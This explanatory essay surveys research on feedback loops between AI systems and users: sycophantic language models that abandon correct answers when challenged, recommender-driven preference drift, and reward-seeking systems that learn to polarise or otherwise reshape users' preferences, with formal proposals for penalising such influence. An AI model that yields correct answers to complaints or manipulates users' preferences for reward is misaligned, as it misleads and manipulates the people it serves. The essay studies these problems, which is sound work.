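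Suppose a useful feature of an assistant fails 30% of the time, and users switch it off at the first failure. After five tries, only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, still use it. By then, the failure rate each user has seen averages 49%, because someone who leaves after one bad try has seen a 100% failure rate. The system no longer learns from those who left, and they won't notice if a later version fails only 5% of the time.

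The loss is worse if the feature serves some people better than others. Imagine a voice assistant that fails 10% of the time for half its users and 50% of the time for the rest, perhaps because of their accents. After five tries, 59% of the first group remain but only 3% of the second. About 95% of the remaining users then come from the group the assistant already understood well, so it gets little data from the people for whom it most needs to improve.

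The bias can appear even if users don't quit altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Ten more results shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one more result shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14, and 59% of them are negative. Each learner averages the results correctly, and the bias comes entirely from when they stop.

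A model that learns to avoid complaints also gets less evidence about how users react to being corrected. In the example with unchanged users, after ten rounds it sticks to a correct answer 31% of the time instead of 90%, so it has only about a third as many chances to learn from their reactions. If users became more willing to accept correction, the model would be slow to learn this.

Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes people persist longer with options that really are bad. A designer could invite a small random group to try a feature again after each update. This would limit the harm from a bad feature while providing evidence about users who had left.

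### When complaints keep a system honest

The arithmetic of the first example also works in reverse. If wrong answers draw complaints 40% of the time and right ones 10%, the same rule raises the share of right answers from 10% to 69% in ten rounds. Complaints then act as a balancing signal, because more errors bring more complaints, and the resulting corrections reduce the errors. This works only if people notice errors in time and complain about them more than about unwelcome truths.

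A complaint can also help within a conversation, by prompting a model to look again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when this improves accuracy overall. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons when challenged, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Asking a model "Are you sure?" raises its accuracy if a, the share of answers it first got right, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B, a small model, first got 66% of its answers right. When Lee allowed it a long reply to the question, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With very short replies, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers,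 and the gain disappeared.

Other models respond much less selectively. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned right answers about 42% of the time when challenged and corrected wrong ones only 12–14% of the time. By Lee's rule, challenging them helps only if fewer than about a quarter of their answers are right initially. The rule is harder to meet as models become more accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time, challenges help only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

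Whether a model rechecks its work after a complaint matters more than how often it changes its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models on arithmetic problems and compared the results with otherwise identical conversations that had no challenge. Under most polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without a challenge, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

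Developers can build this difference into training by rewarding a correct final answer as well as the end of a complaint. In the first example, the penalty from complaints is 0.1 for yielding and 0.4 for holding firm. If an independent check catches 30% of wrongly abandoned answers, and each one caught is penalized as much as a complaint, the penalty for yielding rises to 0.4 and the drift stops. If the check catches more than 30%, training makes the model keep its correct answers more often, even though users still complain about them.

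## How repeated exposure changes preferences

Recommendations can change what a user wants. Suppose a video app shows a woman a chess video because it predicts that she will click. She enjoys it, the app shows her more chess, and after a few months she looks for chess videos herself. This gradual change in what she wants is called preference drift, and the part that the app causes is an induced preference shift. The app can cause this shift without any intention or long-term plan, simply by repeatedly choosing whatever she is most likely to click next. Systems that earn a higher reward by changing what people want are a separate and more worrying case.

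### Interest, clicks and exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model this process with a number μ for the user's interest in an item, which can be a single video or a whole category such as chess. The number is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. In their simulations, the chance that she clicks when the app shows her the item is:

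p = 1/(1 + e^−μ)

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance. After a click, her interest rises by a small amount δ. If she sees the item and doesn't click, it falls by δ. The average change per showing is therefore:

pδ − (1 − p)δ = (2p − 1)δ

If δ is positive, interest tends to rise when a click is more likely than not and to fall otherwise, and the loop reinforces the change in either direction.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two effects that people often confuse. They define an *echo chamber* as a rise or fall in the user's interest through repeated exposure, and a *filter bubble* as the system's selection of limited content. Either can occur without the other. The app could show the woman nothing but chess while her tastes stay the same, or she could come to like chess because her flatmate plays it every evening.

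In *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) study a recommender that offers only categories from the user's recent history. If chess drops out of that history, the recommender never offers it again. They show that someone who takes only recommended items eventually gets stuck in a single category, while someone who ignores the recommendations does not. Selection alone can cause this, without any change in tastes, so it is a filter bubble in Jiang and colleagues' terms, although Xu and colleagues call it an echo chamber. Xu and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, whereas many recommenders work by finding similar items. If enjoying one chess video raises interest in all of them, drift could be faster than Jiang and colleagues' model predicts for any single video.

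### Fifty showings

In the simplest version of the model, interest grows by a fixed percentage each time the app shows the item. With 5% growth, an interest of μ becomes 1.05μ after one more showing and 1.05⁵⁰μ, or about 11.5μ, after 50. Suppose a woman starts with an interest in chess of 0.2 and a man with −0.2, so that both are almost indifferent to it and hard to tell apart. After 50 showings, her interest has risen to about 2.3 and her chance of clicking from 55% to 91%, while his interest has fallen to about −2.3 and his chance of clicking from 45% to 9%.

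The general form is μ′ = (1 + k)μ + b, where b is a constant push. If k is positive, the value −b/k is a tipping point, and interest moves away from it on either side. If k is between −2 and 0, the same value is a resting point, and interest moves toward it. For example, with k = −0.05 and b = 0, the woman's interest shrinks from 0.2 to 0.015 over 50 showings. Whether exposure strengthens or weakens a taste depends on the sign of k, which nobody knows in advance for a given person and item.

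These figures leave out chance. In the click model with steps of δ = 0.1, interest near zero also grows by about 5% per showing on average. But a few missed clicks early on can push a mild liking below zero, after which further showings tend to lower it more. If the app keeps showing the item, about 26% of people who start with an interest of 0.2 end up disliking it. A strong preference can therefore result partly from chance in the first few showings.

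### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues call interest *weakly degenerate* if it is certain to stray beyond any limit one could name, even if it keeps coming back. It is *strongly degenerate* if it also stays away for good. With μₜ for interest at time t and μ₀ for its starting value, the definitions are:

weak: lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

strong: lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

Both must hold with probability 1. For an item that the system keeps showing forever, Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy follows, given a technical continuity condition, if there is some threshold μ° such that:

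P(interest rises) > 0 whenever μ ≥ μ°

P(interest falls) > 0 whenever μ ≤ μ°

Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single step is larger than some constant c, and the average step has a definite direction at the extremes. For some ε above zero:

average change > ε when interest is high enough

average change < −ε when interest is low enough

The click model with a positive δ meets all these conditions, because a devoted fan clicks nearly every time and gains almost δ per showing.

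A user's interest can be weakly degenerate and still stay near zero in practice; only strong degeneracy means that it drifts away for good. Suppose an item has δ = −0.01, so the user likes it slightly less after each click and slightly more after each showing she ignores. Her interest keeps returning to zero and spends about 95% of its time within 0.2 of it. The process is still weakly degenerate because an extremely unlikely run of clicks or ignored showings could carry her interest any distance from zero, but even reaching 1 would take longer than her lifetime.

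### Five recommenders

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a recommender that showed a user five items from a pool of 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. They drew δ for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They write that interest in every item must go to plus or minus infinity, but their strong result covers only the items with a positive δ, about half of the pool. They measured the speed of drift by how far the user's interests had moved from their starting values. In a further test, they let the pool grow.

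| Recommender | Items it shows | Speed of drift | Growth of the pool that stopped drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ | Fastest | None tested |
| Oracle | Those the user likes most now, which it knows exactly | Second | None tested |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the best click rates, drawn at random from the range that fits past clicks | Third | Five new items per round |
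| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | New items first, then those with good click rates or few showings | Fourth | Slower growth, to 600 items after 10,000 rounds |
| Random | Any | Slowest | Slower growth, to 600 items after 10,000 rounds |

Under every recommender except the random one, both the items selected and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. None of the recommenders planned ahead to cause this. Even the Optimal Oracle followed a fixed rule of choosing the items whose appeal changed fastest.

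A user's preferences drifted faster when the recommender predicted them more accurately, because she is most likely to click the items she likes most, and each click strengthens that liking. A less accurate recommender shows her some items she ignores, so her preferences change more slowly.

Adding a little noise to the Oracle sped up drift, although one would expect random exploration to slow it. Without noise, the Oracle kept showing mostly the items the user had liked at the start. With noise, it also showed others, and some of those had a larger δ, so the user's interest in them grew faster. When Jiang and colleagues added more noise, drift slowed again.

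New items helped because the user had to see each old one less often. If the app shows five items per round and gains five new ones each round, it could in principle show each item only once. If it gains fewer, it must show some items repeatedly. A large but fixed pool only delayed drift under Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. It accelerated drift under both Oracles because they had more fast-growing items to choose from. The Oracles also kept showing the same items as the supply grew, so new items help only if the recommender shows them.

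### Saturation, boredom and outside influences

An item with δ = 0.01 that gets a click every time would reach an interest of 50 by the end of the simulation. But at an interest of 5 the chance of a click is already 99.3%, so most of that growth has no visible effect. Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold for interest with upper and lower limits, if degeneracy is defined as approaching a limit. Saturation therefore restricts how extreme a taste can get but does not by itself prevent tastes from narrowing.

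Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, find it implausible that interest in one kind of content could grow without limit. They start instead from *mere exposure*, the well-documented tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their model, each showing moves the user's preference towards the item by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If the fraction is 5% and chess is at 1 on the scale of interest, the man who started at −0.2 would reach 0.91 after 50 showings, instead of sinking to −2.3. The two models make opposite predictions about people who mildly dislike what they see.

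Experiments support neither model fully. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) found that people came to like neutral and mildly pleasant smells more with repetition, but their ratings of unpleasant and very pleasant smells did not change. The result for very pleasant smells looks like saturation, while the result for unpleasant ones suggests that exposure may not weaken or strengthen a dislike.

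Repeated exposure can also bore people. *Headlines win elections*, a study of how news exposure affects voting, reports from earlier research that about 10 showings reliably increase liking, but 30 or more can reverse the effect for some kinds of material. Seeing the same video 50 times would probably put many people off, but seeing 50 different chess videos might not. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that liking also tends to rise when people see images first and rate them later, and to fall when they have to judge the same images repeatedly.

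Boredom turns the reinforcing loop into a balancing one, sometimes with large swings. In another of Curmei and colleagues' models, people come to like content that is better than they expected. A recommender that always shows the current favourite strengthens the user's taste for it at first, but also raises expectations. Eventually a slightly disappointing video makes interest start to fall, and because the recommender keeps showing the same thing, the user loses almost all interest before a new favourite emerges. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports a theoretical model in which very accurate recommendations also cause boredom. In this model, a little randomness again speeds up change, but this time it benefits users by helping them find new tastes.

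Outside influences also pull people back, which Curmei and colleagues model as a steady return to a personal baseline, whatever the recommender shows. If the man's baseline is −0.2 and the return is as strong as the effect of exposure, his interest in chess levels off at 0.4 instead of approaching 1. If the app stops showing chess, his interest fades. A change that depends on continued exposure is less serious than one that lasts after the recommendations stop.

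### Evidence that recommenders narrow what people see

Field studies seem to contradict each other partly because some measure what a system shows, others what people choose, and a few what people think or want.

Audits with automated accounts measure selection. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts with fixed interests. For accounts that began with both cooking and a divisive topic, videos matching their interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but almost all were about cooking. For accounts that began with only a divisive topic and watched cooking videos when TikTok offered them, US politics stayed at 60–80% of the feed, while vaccines and climate change almost disappeared. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that recommendations moved from political videos to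 entertainment instead of deeper into politics. These audits show that selection can be strong and depends on the topic. They can't show an echo chamber, because the accounts' interests are programmed and don't change with what they watch.

*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) compared articles chosen by an algorithm with articles shared by users' contacts, in an experiment with 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat. The algorithm showed people slightly fewer articles on new topics, meaning those they had not clicked in the previous month. Yet a somewhat larger share of the articles they clicked were on new topics, because the algorithm was better at finding new topics that suited them. Users generally preferred familiar topics, and the odds of a click were about half as high for a new one, so some narrowing comes from the users themselves.

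The largest recent experiment also goes against the prediction that better recommendations narrow consumption. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all Netflix employees, compared two versions of the company's recommender among 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One version was left unchanged and the other received every improvement. People with the improved version played 1.2% more distinct titles, and their viewing shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. A related analysis, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimates that random recommendations would cut engagement on Netflix by 16% and hardly increase diversity.

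This may be because, unlike in the simulation, people on Netflix rarely watch the same film 50 times and the catalogue keeps changing. Counting titles can also miss a narrowing of taste, since someone who watches twelve crime series instead of ten has played more titles but not a wider variety. Both groups had personal recommendations, so the experiment measured the effect of improving them, not of having them.

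The older evidence for narrowing comes from Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz et al. found that personalised podcast recommendations increased streams by 28.90% but reduced the diversity of each person's listening by 11.51%. Aridor and colleagues point out that listening across all users nevertheless spread over more podcasts.

The choice of comparison can also hide a trend. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), individual consumption became less diverse over time under every recommender, yet a comparison at the end of the run could make it look as if recommendations had increased diversity. A 60-day experiment that compares two recommenders can't rule out a slow decline under both.

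### Evidence that recommenders change people

It is harder to show that exposure changed what people think or want. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube. Slanted recommendations led people to watch more videos from one side of a political issue, but barely moved their attitudes. The largest detectable effect on policy opinions was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. People watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments are weak evidence against drift over months.

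In a longer trial, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. It had no significant effect on party allegiance or hostility between parties. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

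This asymmetry suggests that some drift lasts, though not necessarily because people's views had hardened. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off, so their own choices about whom to follow kept some of the same material in the chronological feed.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe an experiment on a short-video platform that resembles the simulation in which noise sped up drift. The platform promoted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep, showing them to a random group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. The promotion had made the recommender show celebrity content to people who had seen little of it, and the recommender learned from their response to show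 them more.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender discovered a taste these people already had, but some of the extra viewing could have come from a taste that grew with exposure, because both produce the same clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly. There is strong evidence that recommenders change what people see and choose, but less evidence that they change people's views or tastes, and the effects measured so far are mostly small. None of these studies shows the runaway interest that appeared in the simulation. When a recommender also retrains on many people's choices, changes in their preferences can become linked, which the model of a single user leaves out.

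### Acquired tastes

The same dynamics can change preferences in ways the user welcomes. Curmei and colleagues give the example of Alice, who dislikes sport but comes to appreciate it as she sees more of it. Many people learn to like jazz, olives or chess this way.

A small change to the linear example turns a mild dislike into an acquired taste. Suppose interest still grows by 5% per showing, but familiarity also adds 0.02 each time, so that μ′ = 1.05μ + 0.02. The tipping point moves from 0 to −0.4. A man who starts at −0.2 is now above it, and after 50 showings his interest is about 1.9 and his chance of clicking has risen from 45% to 87%. If he is glad to have discovered chess, this is a virtuous loop by his own standard, though he may not be a neutral judge of the process, because it shaped the tastes he judges it by.

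Hearing music repeatedly can make people like it more, but too much repetition can reverse the effect. In experiments by Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, people who heard music in the background preferred the pieces they had heard more often. When people listened attentively to the most realistic pieces, their liking first rose with repetition and then fell. People may therefore need variety to keep an acquired taste.

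A recommender that always shows the item the user is most likely to click would rarely produce such a change. The man in the example needs 15 showings before he is more likely than not to click, and until then he would be more likely to click almost anything he already likes. To reach 15, he needs a recommender that explores, a friend who keeps suggesting a game, or his own decision to persist.

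## When a system gains by changing what its users want

Suppose a video app earns one point for every click. A woman who likes a bit of everything clicks 40% of the videos it shows her, while fans of celebrity gossip click 90% of the gossip videos they see. Watching twenty gossip videos would turn her into a fan, but she would click only 10% of them. The app would lose 6 clicks by showing them, because 20 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 6. Once she was a fan, it would get half a click more per gossip video than before, so it would make up the loss after 12 more videos and gain from every one after that.

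An app that chose each video for the chance of an immediate click would not show her the gossip, but one rewarded for her clicks over a whole year would gain by showing it. Ordinary exposure can change tastes as a side effect, but here the change raises the reward, so training favours a policy because it changes people. This can happen even if the system has no concept of a preference, because training only has to favour the sequences of videos that lead to more clicks.

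*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a simulation in which a recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones. The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action eventually brings. Chatbots that learn individual preferences could have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which prolonged interaction turns a system's own objectives into its users' wishes, which the system then appears to serve. The paper argues that this is a risk but does not show it happening in existing chatbots.

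### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender's inputs include its users, so besides learning more about them, it can predict clicks more accurately by making their interests more predictable or driving unpredictable users away. The shift can also be desirable, as when a system's warnings lead drivers to avoid the collisions it predicted.

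Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A developer may therefore find no sign that a system manipulates its users, then make a seemingly harmless change to the training method that reveals an existing incentive to do so.

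In one of two small tests for this behavior, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero and is scored on squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. This deliberate error adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and makes the next round easier. A learner fails to the extent that it makes this error.

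The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. It represents any action that gives up immediate reward to put the environment, or a user, into a state that yields more reward later. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the learner should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

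Simple learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the reward had not changed and each copy still trained only on immediate results. Selection between copies explains much of this, because a copy that always cooperates earns 0 per round and outscores one that always defects, which earns −0.5, whenever the method compares them.

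A learner can also fail without any selection. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning that counted only immediate rewards, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, or defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. It rarely switched between the two, and so had little data showing that defection earns more in the short term.

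Context swapping moves each copy to a different environment after every step, so that another copy benefits from its investment. This brought behaviour in both tests close to that of the simple learners in most conditions, but did not work well in a simulated news service. In that simulation, showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, so some drift was inevitable. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

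The same reasoning applies to companies that choose between versions of a product. Even if a model is trained only on users' immediate reactions, a company that keeps the version with the highest use after a week favours versions that change users' habits in ways that increase use. Meta chose between versions of its AI characters this way in week-long trials, although the results don't show that the selection favoured manipulation.

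### Penalising induced preference shifts

One response is to estimate how a system would change its users before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from records of the items earlier recommenders showed and the choices people made. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices and adjust the network until the choices it implies match the recorded ones.

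The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. It estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list, and the simulated user picks an item. The pick becomes part of the user's history, and the process repeats. Repeated runs forecast how the recommender would change its users' preferences.

The forecast does not say whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good and bad changes and instead compare the result with two baselines that they consider relatively safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is "natural" drift, approximated by the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations. The penalised system maximises the sum of three scores for the items that users choose:

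value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural-drift preferences

The three scores differ only in which preferences are used to judge the items. A system that makes someone love items she would otherwise have disliked gains on the first score and loses on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users began near 130°, and the researchers made them more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The researchers compared systems that planned for long-term engagement with myopic ones, which counted only the next step. The systems in the table trained on the simulated users themselves instead of the network's imitation of them, and the researchers calculated the scores from the users' true dynamics, which they call "oracle" training and evaluation.

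| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural drift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term system without a penalty scored highest when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but its recommendations were worth about nothing by the preferences they started with. The penalty reduced the first score by 2.2 points, or about 30%, and raised the other two by 6.3 and 5.7. The higher sum doesn't prove that the penalised system was better for users, since it was trained to maximise that sum. The table does show how much engagement a designer would have to give up to stay close to the baselines.

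A real company would have to rely on the network's imitation of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term systems on this imitation, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the method still worked. But the network estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, and therefore greatly underestimated the problem even though it ranked the two systems correctly.

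All of this took place in a simulation designed so that the system could profit by changing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues noted that no one had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. Their "preferences" also describe what a user would choose now, which may differ from what she values in the long run. The penalty discourages any departure from the baselines, including changes the user would welcome.

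### When the earlier and later selves disagree

The three scores already raise the question of whose judgement should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give it a formal setting. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in steps. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process lets the reward function change with the person:

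M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her judgments. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that someone in cognitive state θ would assign to that step.

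Two cognitive states can assign different rewards to the same step. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every cognitive state the person could reach. To define the best policy for such a problem, someone must first decide which rewards count.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Original Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy theories, while converted Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to conspiracy theories. Over three steps, the totals are:

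| Who judges each step | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 |

In the last row, original Bob rates the first conspiracy theory at −100, and converted Bob rates the next two at 100 each. A system that maximises the sum of these ratings converts Bob against his original wishes.

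One could object that original Bob should give conversion a much lower score if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which nobody knows how to check.

The same numbers also describe a very different case, in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. While tired, she dislikes the nudge as much as Bob dislikes conspiracy theories before his conversion. Once energised, she is as glad of the nudge as Bob is of the influence that converted him. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule that uses only states, actions and rewards can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. Any reason to treat them differently must come from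 information that the model leaves out, such as whether the new beliefs are true or whether the person asked for help.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which rewards count. They add a third person, Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would dislike a poet's life once he had it. The table gives the best action under each rule when Bob starts with his original outlook and Diana starts tired.

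| Rule | Whose rewards count | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Convert | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Convert | Nudge | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
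| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would exist without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, with no influence on preferences allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for one step only | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

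*Real-time reward* and *final reward* both let the system change the preferences used to evaluate it. Final reward gives it more freedom, because the user's original preferences don't count at all. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues liken real-time reward to recommenders that maximise clicks over time. They liken final reward to training on human ratings, because raters judge a chatbot's reply after it may already have influenced them.

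*Initial reward* can lock people in, even though it seems to remove the motive for changing them. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep showing him the theories and win him back if he lost interest. Updating the system's record of his preferences might not help, because he could repeat the preference that the system had maintained. Initial reward can also push people away from their initial selves. For example, Derek's ambition makes encouraging him the best action, even though the encouragement leaves him constantly unhappy.

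*Privileged reward* works if the designer picks the right self, but picking one is the moral decision that the rule was supposed to settle. If the designer chose Derek's ambitious self, the system would still make him miserable.

Two rules refer to how a person would have developed without the system. *Natural shifts reward* scores the system by the standards the person would have had at each point, which avoids some lock-in. It still permits any influence those standards favour, including the influence on Derek. *Constrained real-time reward* forbids the system to alter the course of someone's preferences at all. This protects Derek, but it leaves little for a tutor or a therapy chatbot to do, since people often use these because they want to change.

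*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if every self would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

expected reward of π as judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction as judged by θ, for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that cannot be changed to suit one self better without suiting another worse. It permits influence that every self welcomes, but a single self can veto any action, as tired Diana vetoes every nudge. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. If only inaction passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

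These examples are tiny and deliberately awkward. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule is unsafe as a general guarantee, but designers can't use it to estimate how often the rule would fail among real users.

### Short planning horizons

Bob's case suggests an easier remedy, which is to shorten the system's horizon. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns 100(H − 2) in real-time reward, and doing nothing earns 10H. The first total is larger only when H is at least 3, so a system that counts one or two steps would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two cognitive states and a permanent, predictable change from one to the other. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

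Shortening a system's planning horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon covers. The 2022 simulation is consistent with this. Its myopic recommender without a penalty changed users' preferences less than the long-term one did, and it scored higher when judged by their initial preferences.

But a short horizon can also hide the damage done by harmful influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will show it every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

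Sometimes a system has an incentive to influence its users only at intermediate planning horizons. In another of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction earns 5. Over six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to a horizon of 15 steps. At 16 steps it falls behind again, by 15 to 16. A designer who lengthened the horizon from five steps to ten, hoping to reveal long-term losses, would create the incentive to influence users.

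Short horizons limit a system even when they work. A tutor that plans one step ahead, for example, cannot lead a pupil through a difficult idea. Short horizons are also hard to enforce, as Krueger and colleagues found with their learners, and they do not prevent drift from repeated exposure.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead lets the system plan ahead but not use certain "delicate" conditions as a means to its goal. In its simplest example, a person blocks a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but still uses the short path if the person is not on it. A recommender could treat users' preferences as delicate, responding to changes in taste without planning to cause them. The system then gains nothing by manipulating users,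 but it can still influence them. Carroll and colleagues point out that such side effects can be serious, and they count any change relative to inaction as influence, whether or not the system gains by it.

### Which changes are legitimate?

According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Finding a test that distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate change is difficult.

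Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If the assistant follows her *initial preferences*, it must refuse. This respects a commitment she made for good reasons, but it denies her the right to change her mind. The problem grows with time, because she may have new information or her circumstances may have changed.

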